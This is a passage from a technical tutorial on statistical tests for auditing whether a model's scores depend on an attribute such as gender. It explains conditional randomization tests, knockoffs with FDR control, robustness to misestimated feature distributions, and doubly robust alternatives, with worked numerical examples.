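These methods all reject only when the real T is extreme relative to the redrawn values. In *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021) constructed a strong dependence that leaves the real T in the middle of those values. In their example, A follows a normal distribution around zero, and R is 1/√(10⁻⁶ + A²) plus noise, so R is very large when A is close to zero. T is the sum of squared differences between A and R. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 redraws, a two-sided CRT had zero power.

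The products of A and R explain this, because they account for most of the variation in T between redraws. In the real data, a very large R always comes with a very small A, so their product is never larger than 1, apart from the noise. In a redraw, the same R may be paired with an A of ordinary size and either sign, which moves T far up or far down. The real value of T falls between these extremes.

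Javanmard and Mehrabi's alternative draws several copies of A for each case and ranks the real case among its copies by some score. Under the null hypothesis, every rank is equally likely. The test sorts the ranks into bins and uses Pearson's chi-squared test to check whether the bin counts are even, so a cluster of ranks in the middle also counts as evidence against the null hypothesis. With five bins and 49 copies per case, it detected the dependence more than 99% of the time.

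This test requires the auditor to choose the number of bins and to use a score that can be computed for one case at a time. The usual threshold, which is 9.5 with five bins at the 5% level, is reliable only in large samples. The threshold with a guarantee for any sample size is higher, at 19.1, which makes real dependence harder to detect. If A is binary, most copies tie with the original and the auditor has to break the ties at random. In Javanmard and Mehrabi's example, an ordinary CRT would also have worked with a statistic based on the absolute value of A, but the auditor would have had to think of that statistic.

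### What determines power

*On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2021) shows that no valid test has more power against a specific alternative than a CRT whose T is the likelihood, the probability of the observed responses if that alternative were true. For example, if an auditor suspects that the model takes ten points off women's scores, T should measure how well the scores fit a model with exactly that penalty. Auditors rarely know the alternative this precisely, so in practice they estimate how R depends on A and C and use the fitted model. The result is still a reason to prefer statistics based on how well a model predicts R.

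Katsevich and Ramdas also derive a formula for power when A shifts the response by the same amount β in every case. In a large sample, a CRT of the distilled kind behaves like a test on one normally distributed number with standard deviation 1. Its mean is zero under the null hypothesis. Otherwise its mean is

√n × β × s / √(σ² + E²)

Here s is the standard deviation of A given C, σ is the random variation in R, and E is the typical error in the auditor's prediction of R from C. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the test statistic is outside ±1.96.

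Suppose a model scores women 2 points lower than comparable men, scores vary by 10 points among comparable applicants, and the auditor predicts from C perfectly. If C carries no information about gender and half the applicants are women, s is 0.5 and the test needs about 780 applicants for 80% power. If C predicts gender with 99% certainty, s is only about 0.1 and the test needs nearly 20,000 applicants for the same power. Predicting R poorly does less damage, since an error E of 10 points would only double the number of applicants needed.

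The formula also bears on how much effort to put into modelling C. In *A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs*, Wang and Janson (2020) compare statistics for a linear model with many features. One is the raw association between A and R, which was misleading when the auditor compared it with a plain shuffle but is valid when compared with the right redraws. With half as many features as cases, it has more power than the coefficient from ordinary regression whenever C explains less than half of the variation in R that A leaves unexplained. The distilled lasso, if well tuned, is at least as powerful as either.

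The formula grows with √n, so a large enough sample will reveal any fixed effect. Katsevich and Ramdas prove that this happens even if the auditor predicts R poorly. With about 314,000 applicants in the balanced example, the test would have an 80% chance of flagging a gap of a tenth of a point.

### Effect sizes and non-significant results

If the company with two departments used a model with the 2-point gap, s would be 0.4, and a test on its 200 applicants would miss the gap about four times out of five. More applicants would help, but not if the statistic cannot detect the dependence. *Conditional Independence Testing Using Exchangeable Pairs* (2025) notes that a CRT fails to reject if its statistic does not distinguish the null hypothesis from the alternative. When a test fails to reject, the auditor can report that it found no evidence that the model uses gender, but not that the model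 does not use gender. The auditor also cannot keep adding applicants until the p-value drops below 0.05, because repeated looks raise the false alarm rate, although there are sequential tests for data that arrive over time (*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models*, 2026).

An effect size helps the auditor interpret both significant and non-significant results. *Floodgate* (2020) measures how much adding A to C reduces the mean squared error of the best possible prediction of R. In the balanced example, where the gap is 2 points, adding A would reduce this error from 101 to 100. Floodgate gives a lower confidence bound on the reduction using any model the auditor fits, and a worse model usually only lowers the bound. A bound well above zero shows that the dependence is not negligible. A regulator, though, would probably find "women score 2 points lower" easier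 to judge than a 1% change in squared error.

To support a claim that the model makes little use of A, the auditor needs an upper bound on the size of the gap. They first decide what counts as little, say an average gap of less than 1 point, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the average gap lies between −1 and 1. With the company's 200 applicants, a 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points either side of the estimate, so no result could support the claim. With 10,000 applicants and the same s, it would extend about half a point. An estimate of 0.2 would give an interval from −0.3 to 0.7, which is good evidence that the average gap is small.

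That bound applies only to the average. A model that subtracts 5 points from women's scores in one department and adds 5 in another could pass, so the auditor should also set a margin for each department, which requires more applicants. An upper bound on every kind of dependence is much harder to get, because R could depend on A in a pattern that the auditor's model missed.

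## Knockoffs for testing many features at once

An auditor who does not know which proxy to suspect may want to test many résumé features, such as schools, clubs, hobbies and employment gaps, to find the ones that affect a model's score. With 1,000 features, the original CRT would take about 20 million model fits, while knockoffs take one. The auditor gives every feature an artificial copy, fits a single model to all 2,000 columns, and reports the features that predict the response much better than their copies. Barber and Candès introduced the method for linear regression in 2015. Candès and colleagues later extended it to any relationship between features and response, provided the auditor knows the joint distribution of the features.

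The features are A₁, …, Aₚ and their copies are Ã₁, …, Ãₚ. We test each feature in turn as A, with all the other features as C. If the features include membership of a women's football club and attendance at a women's college, a finding about the club means that scores differ between members and non-members who match on every other feature, including the college. If two columns carry exactly the same information, such as a gender field and a title of Mr or Ms, C determines A when either column is tested, so both null hypotheses are true even if the model relies heavily on gender.

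### Making the copies

Knockoffs must have two properties:

- Swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged.
- Given the original features, the copies are independent of R.

The second property holds automatically if the auditor makes the copies without looking at R. The swap property is harder to achieve. Shuffled columns and separate CRT redraws both lack it. Take two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9. If the auditor redraws each one given the other, the two copies have a correlation of only about 0.73, so swapping both features with their copies changes the joint distribution. Candès and colleagues prove that the auditor can achieve the swap property by making the copies one at a time, drawing each given the other original features and all the copies made so far. But the distributions this requires soon become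 complicated.

Normally distributed features have a simpler solution. Scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Σ be the matrix of their correlations. The auditor makes the features and copies jointly normal with the covariance matrix

G = [ Σ, Σ − D ; Σ − D, Σ ]

where D is a diagonal matrix with entries s₁, …, sₚ. In practice, this means drawing the copies of a case A (a row of feature values) from a normal distribution with mean A − AΣ⁻¹D and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D. Each copy then has the same correlation with every other feature as the original has. Only its correlation with its own original, 1 − sⱼ, is left to choose.

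The auditor would like that correlation to be zero, but G is a possible covariance matrix only if 2Σ − D has no negative eigenvalues. For two features with correlation ρ and a common value of s, s can be at most 2(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the copies can be uncorrelated with their originals. With ρ = 0.9, the correlation between each copy and its original is at least 0.8, and with ρ = 0.99 it is at least 0.98. The copy of A₁ must have the same correlation with A₂ as A₁ does, so when that correlation is high, the copy must also be highly correlated with A₁.

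A feature can't predict R much better than a copy that is almost identical to it. If we measure importance by covariance with R and the effect is weak, the number of cases needed for a given reliability is proportional to 1/s. At ρ = 0.99, the auditor needs 50 times as many cases as with uncorrelated copies.

Long lists of features make this worse. A common s can be at most twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which tends to be tiny when there are many features, and Candès and colleagues warn that power is then very low. They recommend choosing each sⱼ separately to minimise the total correlation between features and their copies. Even the best possible knockoffs can have far less power than dividing the significance level by the number of tests, which is usually considered a crude correction. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) describe such a case in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*,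 where many treatments share one control group in the linear regression version of the method. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists generating powerful knockoffs as a direction for research.

### Comparing each feature with its copy

The auditor next fits a model that predicts R from all the features and copies, and computes for each feature

Wⱼ = importance of Aⱼ − importance of Ãⱼ

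As in the CRT, the responses stay fixed. With the lasso, importance can be the absolute value of a feature's coefficient. The auditor may instead use a random forest, or tune the model by cross-validation, as long as the procedure treats originals and copies alike. Swapping a feature with its copy must reverse the sign of its W and leave the other W's unchanged.

If a feature is null, meaning that R is independent of it given the other features, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. By the swap property, swapping the feature with its copy doesn't change how the columns are distributed. It doesn't change their relationship to R either, because R depends on neither of them once the other features are known. The data are therefore equally likely with the two columns swapped, and the swap turns W into −W. The same argument applies to any group of null features at once, so the signs of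 their W's are independent fair coin flips, whatever the sizes of the W's.

The negative W's can therefore stand in for the false findings. If three null features have a W of −2 or below, we should expect about three null features at 2 or above. The knockoff+ filter uses this to choose a threshold. It takes the smallest t among the observed sizes of W for which

(1 + number of W's at or below −t) / (number of W's at or above t) ≤ q

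and selects every feature whose W is at least t. Here q is the target for the FDR.

For example, let q = 0.2 and suppose twelve features have W = 9, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3.5, 3, −2.5, 2, −1, 0.8 and −0.5. The filter tries the thresholds from the bottom up:

| t | W's at or above t | W's at or below −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 4/9 = 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
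| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 |

The threshold is 3, and the auditor reports seven features.

### Why the FDR stays below q

The filter picks t after looking at the data, which could in principle favour thresholds where the null features happen to have few negative W's. The proof has to rule this out. Let V⁺ be the number of null features with W at or above t, and V⁻ the number with W at or below −t. The share of false findings among the selected features is

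V⁺ / selected = [V⁺ / (1 + V⁻)] × [(1 + V⁻) / selected]

The second bracket is at most q at the chosen threshold, because V⁻ cannot exceed the number of W's at or below −t. We still need to show that the first bracket is at most 1 on average.

Start with t so low that all m null features count. V⁺ is then the number of heads in m fair coin tosses, and the average of V⁺/(1 + V⁻) works out to 1 − 2⁻ᵐ, which is below 1. Now raise t, so that features drop out one at a time. If a positive and b negative null features remain, the next null feature to drop out is positive with probability a/(a + b). The ratio after it drops out is, on average,

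a/(a + b) × (a − 1)/(1 + b) + b/(a + b) × a/b = a/(1 + b)

which is the same as before. (If b = 0, the ratio falls from a to a − 1.) The ratio therefore never tends to rise. The filter stops at the first threshold that passes, and its decision to stop uses only the counts so far. By the optional stopping theorem, which also says that a gambler can't profit from a fair game by choosing when to leave, the average ratio at the stopping point is still at most 1. The FDR is therefore at most q.

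The added one keeps the ratio bounded when there are no negatives. Without it, the filter in the example would stop at t = 2 and select eight features. Candès and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for that version. Their guarantee adds 1/q to the number of selected features before calculating the false share.

The proof needs the coin flips to be independent as well as fair, so the threshold is not safe for every score that is symmetric around zero. Zhang (2026), in *Mirror and knockoff+ thresholds under dependence*, studies the case where every feature is null and the scores are normally distributed with a shared source of noise. In about half of datasets, the shared noise pushes most scores upwards, and the filter reports a long list of false findings. As the number of features grows, the FDR approaches one half for any positive correlation, however small q is. Properly constructed knockoffs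 avoid this problem, but knockoffs built from the wrong feature distribution can make the coin flips unfair and also raise the FDR above q.

Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only the average proportion of false findings over repetitions of the whole audit, with new data and new knockoff copies each time. An FDR of 10% could mean that nine audits in ten have no false findings and that every finding in the tenth is false. An auditor who reports twenty features at q = 0.1 therefore cannot tell the vendor that at most two of them are wrong.

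### Ten features or none

The numerator of the ratio is never less than 1, so the filter reports nothing unless at least 1/q features are above the threshold, which is ten features at q = 0.1 and twenty at q = 0.05. In the example, an auditor who had chosen q = 0.1 would have reported nothing, because the ratio never falls below 1/7. Luo and colleagues point out that the filter can report nothing even when several features would individually pass a strict test. If a hiring model uses only gender and four other features out of 200, the filter at q = 0.1 will usually return an empty list, however large the audit is.

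The minimum also makes the filter very unlikely to report any features when the score depends on none of them. At q = 0.1, a report in that case nearly always requires the ten W's largest in absolute value to all be positive by chance, which happens in about one audit in 1,000.

Knockoff+ therefore cannot test one protected attribute. With gender as the only feature, the ratio is never below 1. The sign of a single W carries little evidence, since a feature the model ignores gets a positive sign half the time. Wang and Janson describe these signs as "one-bit" p-values. Adding features to reach the minimum changes the hypothesis, because gender is then tested with all of them held fixed, including its proxies. The CRT is the right tool for a single attribute, and it lets the auditor leave the proxies out of C.

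Watson and Wright's test checks whether a model's errors grow when knockoff copies replace the original features. It works for one feature or a group, and a paired t-test on the errors gives a p-value and a confidence interval. To audit a model's use of gender with this test, the auditor would train their own model to predict R instead of the true outcome.

The knockoff filter is better suited to screening, where the auditor has hundreds of candidate proxies, or thousands of features from inside a language model, and expects dozens to matter. It takes less computation than the CRT but has less power. Wang and Janson compare the two in a linear model with independent, normally distributed features, applying a similar selection rule to the CRT p-values. When both methods use the covariance between feature and response, knockoffs need effects about 1.4 times as large for the same power. When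 both use ordinary regression coefficients, the gap is wider because adding the knockoff copies doubles the number of columns. With 40% as many features as cases, the effects must be about 2.4 times as large. For only a few dozen features, the CRT is probably fast enough to run, and its greater power makes it the better choice.

### Different lists from the same data

The knockoff copies are random, so two auditors with the same data and the same method can report different features. Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, ran the filter 50 times on 1,840 samples of HIV to find which of 219 mutations make the virus resistant to a drug. Many mutations appeared in some lists but not others. In an audit, a vendor could rerun the analysis until an embarrassing feature disappeared, and an auditor could rerun it until one appeared. The FDR guarantee applies to a run chosen in advance,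 so it covers neither of these cases.

A natural remedy is to run the filter many times and keep the features that it selects often. Ren and colleagues proposed this in 2021, but they could bound only the expected number of false findings and not the FDR. Ren and Barber recover the FDR guarantee by weighting the runs. In each run, a selected feature scores

e = p / (1 + number of W's at or below −t)

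where p is the number of features and t is that run's threshold. An unselected feature scores 0. The auditor averages each feature's scores over the runs and reports the k features with the highest averages, where k is the largest number for which all k averages are at least p/(qk). The bound on V⁺/(1 + V⁻) implies that the scores of the null features add up to at most p on average. Averaging over runs preserves this, and it is enough to keep the FDR below q.

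In the example, each of the seven selected features scores 12/(1 + 0) = 12. Suppose that over many runs six of them average 12, the seventh averages 7.2 because it appears in only 60% of the lists, and the other five features average 0. Reporting seven features requires each to average at least 12/(0.2 × 7), or about 8.6, and the seventh falls short. Reporting six requires each to average at least 12/(0.2 × 6) = 10, so the auditor reports the six that average 12.

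On the HIV data, Ren and Barber averaged over 100 sets of copies and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The procedure selected nearly every mutation in almost all of the repetitions or in almost none. In their simulations, averaging had similar power to a single run when effects were strong and somewhat less when they were weak. Averaging does not remove the minimum list length, because no score can exceed p and a list of k features requires averages of at least p/(qk).

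Conditional calibration can remove the minimum number of selections. The ordinary filter's FDR is often well below the allowed level q, and calibration uses the difference to select features that the filter missed. Luo and colleagues give each unselected feature a second test, with a threshold set so that the total FDR stays below q. Their method never selects fewer features than the filter it starts from. Lee and Ren (2024), in *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, apply the idea to averaged scores. They redraw one feature at a time given the others, as in the CRT, and rerun the averaging on each redrawn dataset to estimate how large that feature's score tends to be when it is null. They tested the method on 200 features of which nine mattered, one fewer than the ordinary filter needs at q = 0.1. Averaging alone had almost no power at the usual settings, while the calibrated version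 found nearly all nine when the effects were strong. The redraws require much of the computation that knockoffs were meant to avoid.

*A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (Sun, Cai and Zhong, 2025) averages each feature's W over many runs, ranks the features by that average, and selects as many from the top as a single run selected on average. In the paper's simulations, this found more features than averaging the scores did, especially when the features were correlated. The paper proves that the FDR approaches its target as the sample grows, whereas Ren and Barber's guarantee holds at any sample size. If a vendor is likely to contest the result, Ren and Barber's stronger guarantee seems worth some lost power.

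## What happens when the feature distribution is only estimated

The guarantees for the CRT and knockoffs assume that the auditor knows the distribution of A given C. In practice auditors have to estimate it, and Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test avoids this problem by being valid for every distribution. If C is continuous and a test raises an alarm at most 5% of the time whenever R is independent of A given C, whatever the distributions involved, then it also raises an alarm at most 5% of the time when R does depend on A given C. This holds however strong the dependence and however large the sample, so the test detects dependence no better than raising an alarm at random in 5% of audits.

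### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The proof works by encoding A in the digits of C. Suppose C is years of experience and a model gives women much lower scores than men with the same experience. We truncate every applicant's experience to four decimal places and write a 1 in the fifth place for women and a 0 for men. This changes nobody's experience by more than an hour. But C now determines A, so in the altered data R is independent of A given C, and a valid test can reject independence at most 5% of the time. The original data are almost identical, so the test must be about as unlikely to reject independence there.

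A test could be designed to detect A hidden in the fifth decimal. Shah and Peters therefore consider many different ways to hide A, which overlap very little, and show that for any given test, at least one of them escapes detection.

The theorem requires continuity only of C, so it still applies if A is gender and R is a yes-or-no decision. It does not apply if C takes only a few values, since the auditor can then shuffle A among cases with the same value of C. Shuffling A across all cases also gives a valid test of unconditional independence for any distribution, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to hold a continuous C fixed.

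For the test to have any power, the auditor has to rule out some of the distributions in which A is hidden in C. The auditor can do this by knowing the distribution of A given C, or by assuming that the average of A changes smoothly with C. Hiding A in C is more plausible in audits than it seems from the proof. A résumé may reveal gender through details that the auditor's model of A treats as noise. An audited model that responds only to those details would then seem to use gender itself, even though the details are part of C.

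### How far the false alarm rate can rise

In the made-up company, women are 20% of the applicants to department 1. Suppose the auditor had estimated 24% from old applications, and that gender plays no part in hiring within either department. The redraws would contain 38.4 women on average among the 90 people hired, instead of 36, so the real hires would tend to include fewer women than the redraws. A one-sided test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 12% of the time, or about 60% of the time in a company ten times as large with the same wrong estimate. The rate rises because a larger sample makes the test better at detecting any difference between real and redrawn data, including one caused by the auditor's wrong estimate.

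Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, put a limit on the damage. For a CRT at level α,

false alarm rate ≤ α + d(true, fitted)

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The two distributions here are the true and fitted ones for the whole column of n values of A, given the n values of C. If the real column had come from the fitted distribution, the test would be exact. Drawing it from the true distribution instead can change the probability of any event by at most d, and a false alarm is one such event. The auditor must fit the distribution and choose the statistic without looking at A or R in the test data. Berrett and colleagues also show that with many redraws, some statistic at some level comes arbitrarily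 close to the limit, so no better bound can hold for every statistic.

For a normally distributed A, we can work out the bound by hand. Suppose the fitted mean of A is off by δ standard deviations in every case. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they give to the data. Here it is δ²/2 for one case and nδ²/2 for n independent cases. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so

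d ≤ √(nδ²/4) = δ√n/2

With 1,000 cases, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound on the total variation distance of 0.16 for δ = 0.01 and 0.79 for δ = 0.05. A test at the 5% level could therefore have a false alarm rate of up to 21% for the smaller δ, and the bound of 84% for the larger δ is practically useless. The exact distances, 0.13 and 0.57, are a little smaller but not much more reassuring.

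Ordinary statistics do far better than the worst case. The distilled statistic adds up (R − predicted R) × (A − expected A) over all cases. An error in the expected value of A shifts this sum systematically only if the auditor's prediction of R is wrong in the same cases. If the two errors line up perfectly, the shift in standard deviations is

√n × δ × E / √(σ² + E²)

where E is again the typical error in predicting R from C and σ is the random variation in R. The table shows what this means for the false alarm rate of a two-sided test at the 5% level with 1,000 cases.

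| Typical error in the mean of A (δ) | Bound for any statistic | Distilled, R predicted poorly (E = σ) | Distilled, R predicted well (E = σ/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21% | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 20% | 5.3% |

A good model of R can therefore make up for a mediocre model of A, which is another reason besides power to put effort into predicting R.

### How much data the sampler needs

An auditor can fit the conditional sampler to unlabelled cases, which have values of A and C but no R, such as applications that the audited model never scored. For a linear model of A with k coefficients, fitted to N unlabelled cases, δ is about √(k/N). To keep δ√n/2 below 0.05 in a test on 1,000 cases, δ must be about 0.003 or less. With 20 coefficients, that requires about two million applications. More generally, Berrett and colleagues conclude that N should be much larger than n × k for models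 with k parameters, and larger still if the auditor does not assume a particular form for the relationship between A and C.

The unlabelled cases can come from a different population if the distribution of A given C is the same there. For example, applications to another employer would work if women make up the same share of applicants with any given record at both employers.

In Berrett and colleagues' simulations, the CRT needed much less data than the bound suggests. With 50 test cases and 20 variables in C, its false alarm rate was very close to 5% as soon as N was larger than n, although at N = 100 the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. But this was an easy case, because C explained only about 5% of the variation in R, so the sampler's errors could correlate only weakly with R. In a hiring audit, C should explain much of the score, and a statistic that does not adjust for C, such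 as the plain correlation used in these simulations, would be more vulnerable to those errors. When they fitted the sampler to the test cases, which their theory does not cover, the test raised somewhat too few false alarms in small samples, and they left the reason open.

Knockoffs need even more, because the auditor has to model every feature given all the others. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, measure the error for each feature Aⱼ by

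K̂Lⱼ = Σ log [ P(Aⱼ) Q(Ãⱼ) / ( Q(Aⱼ) P(Ãⱼ) ) ]

where the sum runs over the n cases, and P and Q are the true and fitted distributions of the feature given that case's other features. This estimated KL divergence shows how clearly the data would reveal, to someone who knew P, which column is the original and which is the copy. With perfect copies it is zero, and the sign of a null feature's W is a fair coin flip. If it is at most ε, a positive sign is at most e^ε times as likely as a negative one. It follows that, for any choice of ε,

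FDR ≤ q × e^ε + P(K̂Lⱼ > ε for some null feature)

At q = 0.1, keeping every K̂Lⱼ below 0.2 would limit the FDR to 12.2%. A bound that covers every selection method could hardly be tighter, because Barber and colleagues construct one whose FDR would be 10% if Q were correct but is at least 11.8% if a single feature's K̂Lⱼ nearly always exceeds 0.2. A few features that the auditor models badly can produce any number of false findings, but null features with good copies still make up at most q × e^ε of the reported list on average.

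The auditor cannot calculate K̂Lⱼ without knowing P, but can work out how accurate the feature model has to be. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and 200 yes-or-no résumé features, and the fitted odds of each feature are always within 1% of the true odds. K̂Lⱼ could still reach about 1.5, which allows an FDR of 45%. To keep it below 0.2, the odds would have to be within about 0.14%. For normally distributed features, each directly related to at most s others, Barber and colleagues find that N unlabelled cases are enough if N is much larger than n × s × (log p)², where n is the number of cases in the test and p is the number of features. With s = 10, that means many more than 280,000 unlabelled cases in this example.

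Barber and colleagues expect the FDR to be lower in practice, since nobody chooses W to expose flaws in the copies. *ARK* (2023) argues that KL divergence is too strict a measure, and instead pairs the approximate copies with perfect ones and measures how close they are. Its requirements are milder but depend partly on specific models of the data, which the bound from Barber and colleagues does not need. Barber and colleagues also point to examples with heavy-tailed features in which the copies matched the features' means and correlations, but the FDR still rose above its target.

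### What each alternative has to get right

By the impossibility theorem, every alternative to a known distribution of A given C must assume something else.

| Test | What the auditor must get right | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional permutation test | How the distribution of A changes with C | Exact |
| CRT with unknown parameters | The type of distribution, or which features are directly related | Exact |
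| GCM and PCM | Averages given C, to moderate accuracy | In large samples |
| Maxway CRT | A given C and R given C, where accuracy in one makes up for errors in the other | Approximate |
| Semi-knockoffs | The average of A given C, and given C and R | Exact for known averages, conjectured for fitted ones |

Berrett and colleagues' conditional permutation test reorders the observed values of A instead of drawing new ones, and favours orders that are likely under the fitted distribution. If a man applied to department 1 and a woman applied to department 2, the odds of exchanging their genders are (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.8), or 1 to 16. A computer can produce suitable orders by picking many random pairs and deciding whether to exchange each one using odds calculated this way.

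Because reordering keeps the number of women the same, the permutation test remains exact if the fitted odds of being a woman are wrong by the same factor for every applicant, as they might be if the auditor fitted the sampler in an industry with fewer women. It loses this guarantee if the auditor is wrong about how the odds vary with C. In simulations where the sampler was linear but the true relationship was curved, both the permutation test and the CRT produced too many false alarms, though the permutation test was often much less affected. The permutation test had slightly less power than the CRT.

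Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Multivariate Conditional Independence Using Exchangeable Sampling and Sufficient Statistics*, avoid estimating the unknown parameters. Their copies of A preserve every summary of the data that carries information about those parameters, so the auditor can make the copies without knowing the parameters. For yes-or-no features, the summary is the number of women in each group of applicants who match on the related features, and the auditor shuffles gender within each group. For normally distributed features, the auditor regresses A on C, keeps the fitted values and replaces the residuals with randomly rotated ones. Both versions are exact for any sample size and need no separate data to estimate the parameters. However, the version for yes-or-no features has no power if the groups are too small to shuffle. The version for normal features assumes A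 and C are jointly normal, and its simplest form needs more cases than variables in C.

The method can also test several attributes together, which helps when each has only a weak effect. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations with eight features, a classical joint test had over 60% power, while separate CRTs with a correction for multiple testing had less than 15%.

Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which uses the same products of residuals as the distilled CRT but involves no redraws. The auditor predicts A and R from C with any regression method and computes

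T = √n × (mean of the products) / (standard deviation of the products)

In large samples, T has a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors is much smaller than 1/n. With 1,000 cases and variables scaled to a variance of 1, typical errors well below 0.18 in both predictions are enough. This is far easier to achieve than the 0.003 required by the worst-case CRT bound. Statisticians call this kind of test doubly robust because a very good model of one variable can make up for a poorer model of the other.

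The denominator matters because an ordinary partial correlation test, which divides by the product of the two residuals' standard deviations, goes wrong if A and R both vary more at some values of C than at others. Shah and Peters give an example in which A and R are each C multiplied by separate random noise. In that example, a partial correlation test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm about 26% of the time, even with perfect predictions.

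As with distillation, the products can cancel if a model favours men in some occupations and women in others, and the GCM then has no power. Shah and Peters suggest computing T for many transformed versions of A and R, chosen in advance, and basing the test on the largest. For example, the auditor could look at gender separately within each occupation. Lundborg and colleagues later developed the projected covariance measure (PCM), which learns a transformation from the data. It uses one part of the data to find a function of A and C that improves the prediction of R, and tests that function on the rest. Splitting the data reduces power somewhat, but the auditor does not have to guess where the model treats men and women differently.

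The Maxway CRT, by Li and Liu, makes redraws doubly robust by using a model of R given C to adjust the sampler. Its excess false alarm rate depends on the product of the two models' errors, plus the error in the adjustment. Lin and colleagues caution that such guarantees hold only as the sample grows and may be unreliable in small samples.

Double robustness suits model audits particularly well because an auditor who can query the model may be able to collect as many scores as they like and predict R very accurately. Geneticists, by contrast, have plenty of genomes but few patients with a known diagnosis, so they concentrate on modelling the features. In an audit of a single attribute such as gender, a distilled CRT or a GCM with careful models of both A and R therefore seems the best default.

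*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) replaces the sampler with two regressions, one predicting A from C alone and the other predicting A from C and R. The auditor adds a residual from a randomly chosen case to each prediction, which gives two artificial values of A, then puts each value in turn into a model that predicts R and compares the errors. Under the null hypothesis, R does not help to predict A, so neither value should give larger errors than the other. If R depends on A, the value built using R should usually give smaller errors. A Wilcoxon test on the pairs of errors gives a p-value, and the knockoff filter can select among many features. The comparison never uses the original value of A, so the auditor can train the model on the same cases without holding any out.

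If the auditor knows both averages exactly, the false alarm rate and the FDR stay within their limits at any sample size. For fitted averages, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the coefficients of the two regressions differ by an amount of order 1/√n under the null hypothesis. A test on n cases can detect differences of about that size, so this result does not guarantee calibration, and the rest of their argument is a conjecture. The conjecture held in their simulations with 300 cases and 50 features, where the method controlled false alarms and had noticeably more power than the holdout randomization test. It also had more power than the distilled CRT when an irrelevant feature closely tracked the only relevant one.

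### Checking the sampler

Before running the test, an auditor can check the sampler on unlabelled cases that played no part in fitting it, for example by redrawing A for these cases and training a classifier to distinguish real rows from redrawn ones. If the classifier does reliably better than chance on new rows, the sampler is wrong. The classifier needs both A and C as inputs, because a sampler can produce the right share of women overall but the wrong share among some kinds of applicant. Blain and colleagues have proposed the same kind of check for knockoffs, where the classifier compares rows before and after swapping a random set of features with their copies.

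Even if a classifier does no better than chance at telling sampled feature values from real ones, the sampler may still not be good enough. With δ = 0.05, the best possible classifier would be right only about 51% of the time, yet an error of that size can raise the false alarm rate of a distilled CRT on 1,000 cases from 5% to 20%. An auditor who already suspects that the fitted mean is off by a constant, and tests only for that, would need about 3,100 cases for an 80% chance of detecting δ = 0.05 and about 78,000 for δ = 0.01. A classifier that isn't limited to that one kind of error will usually need more.

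Another check is to plant a feature that cannot affect R and see how often the test flags it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues added such a feature to a breast cancer dataset whose truly relevant features are unknown. The planted feature had a correlation of 0.6 with the original ones, and Semi-knockoffs kept the false alarm rate under control. However, a planted feature is usually easy to model, while gender may depend on a work history in far more complicated ways.

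To check the sampler on the real A, the auditor can generate artificial scores from C alone and run the whole test on them with the real values of A and C. Any alarm is then false, because the artificial scores don't depend on A once C is known. They should depend on C in much the same way as the real scores do, since the sampler's errors do the most harm when they correlate with patterns in R. If the artificial scores lack such a pattern, the check won't detect the false alarms it causes.

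Both kinds of planting require many repetitions, preferably on different sets of cases. A test with a true false alarm rate of 10% would raise two or fewer alarms in 50 independent runs about 11% of the time, so it could easily be mistaken for a test at the 5% level. With 1,000 runs, the auditor could easily distinguish 5% from 10%. If the auditor has replaced a text or image C with an embedding, a classifier that receives only the embedding cannot detect that the embedding has lost important information.

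## Tests that regenerate part of the input and query the model again

An auditor who can run the model does not need a record of past decisions. They can remove one part of an input, have a generative model fill the gap with something plausible, and run the audited model on the result. If the output for the real input is unusual compared with the outputs for many such replacements, the removed part was influencing the model. In this test, A is the removed part, such as a patch of pixels or a word, and C is the rest of the input. The auditor tests one input at a time and gets a new R for each redraw of A, whereas the CRT redraws A across many cases and keeps R fixed.

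### The replacement null

Burns and colleagues proposed two tests of this kind in 2020. Their null hypothesis is that the output for the real input could just as well have come from an input in which A was replaced with a random draw from a distribution Q. The auditor chooses Q, which should produce plausible but uninformative content, such as background in place of an object.

The first test, the Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT), works as follows.

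1. Run the model on the real input and compute a statistic t from the output, such as the score for the predicted class.
2. Draw a replacement for A from Q given the rest of the input, run the model again and recompute the statistic.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are K replacements, and compute the p-value as in the CRT.
4. Do the same for each of the N parts to be tested, and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This rejects the i smallest p-values, where i is the largest number for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/N and α is the target FDR.

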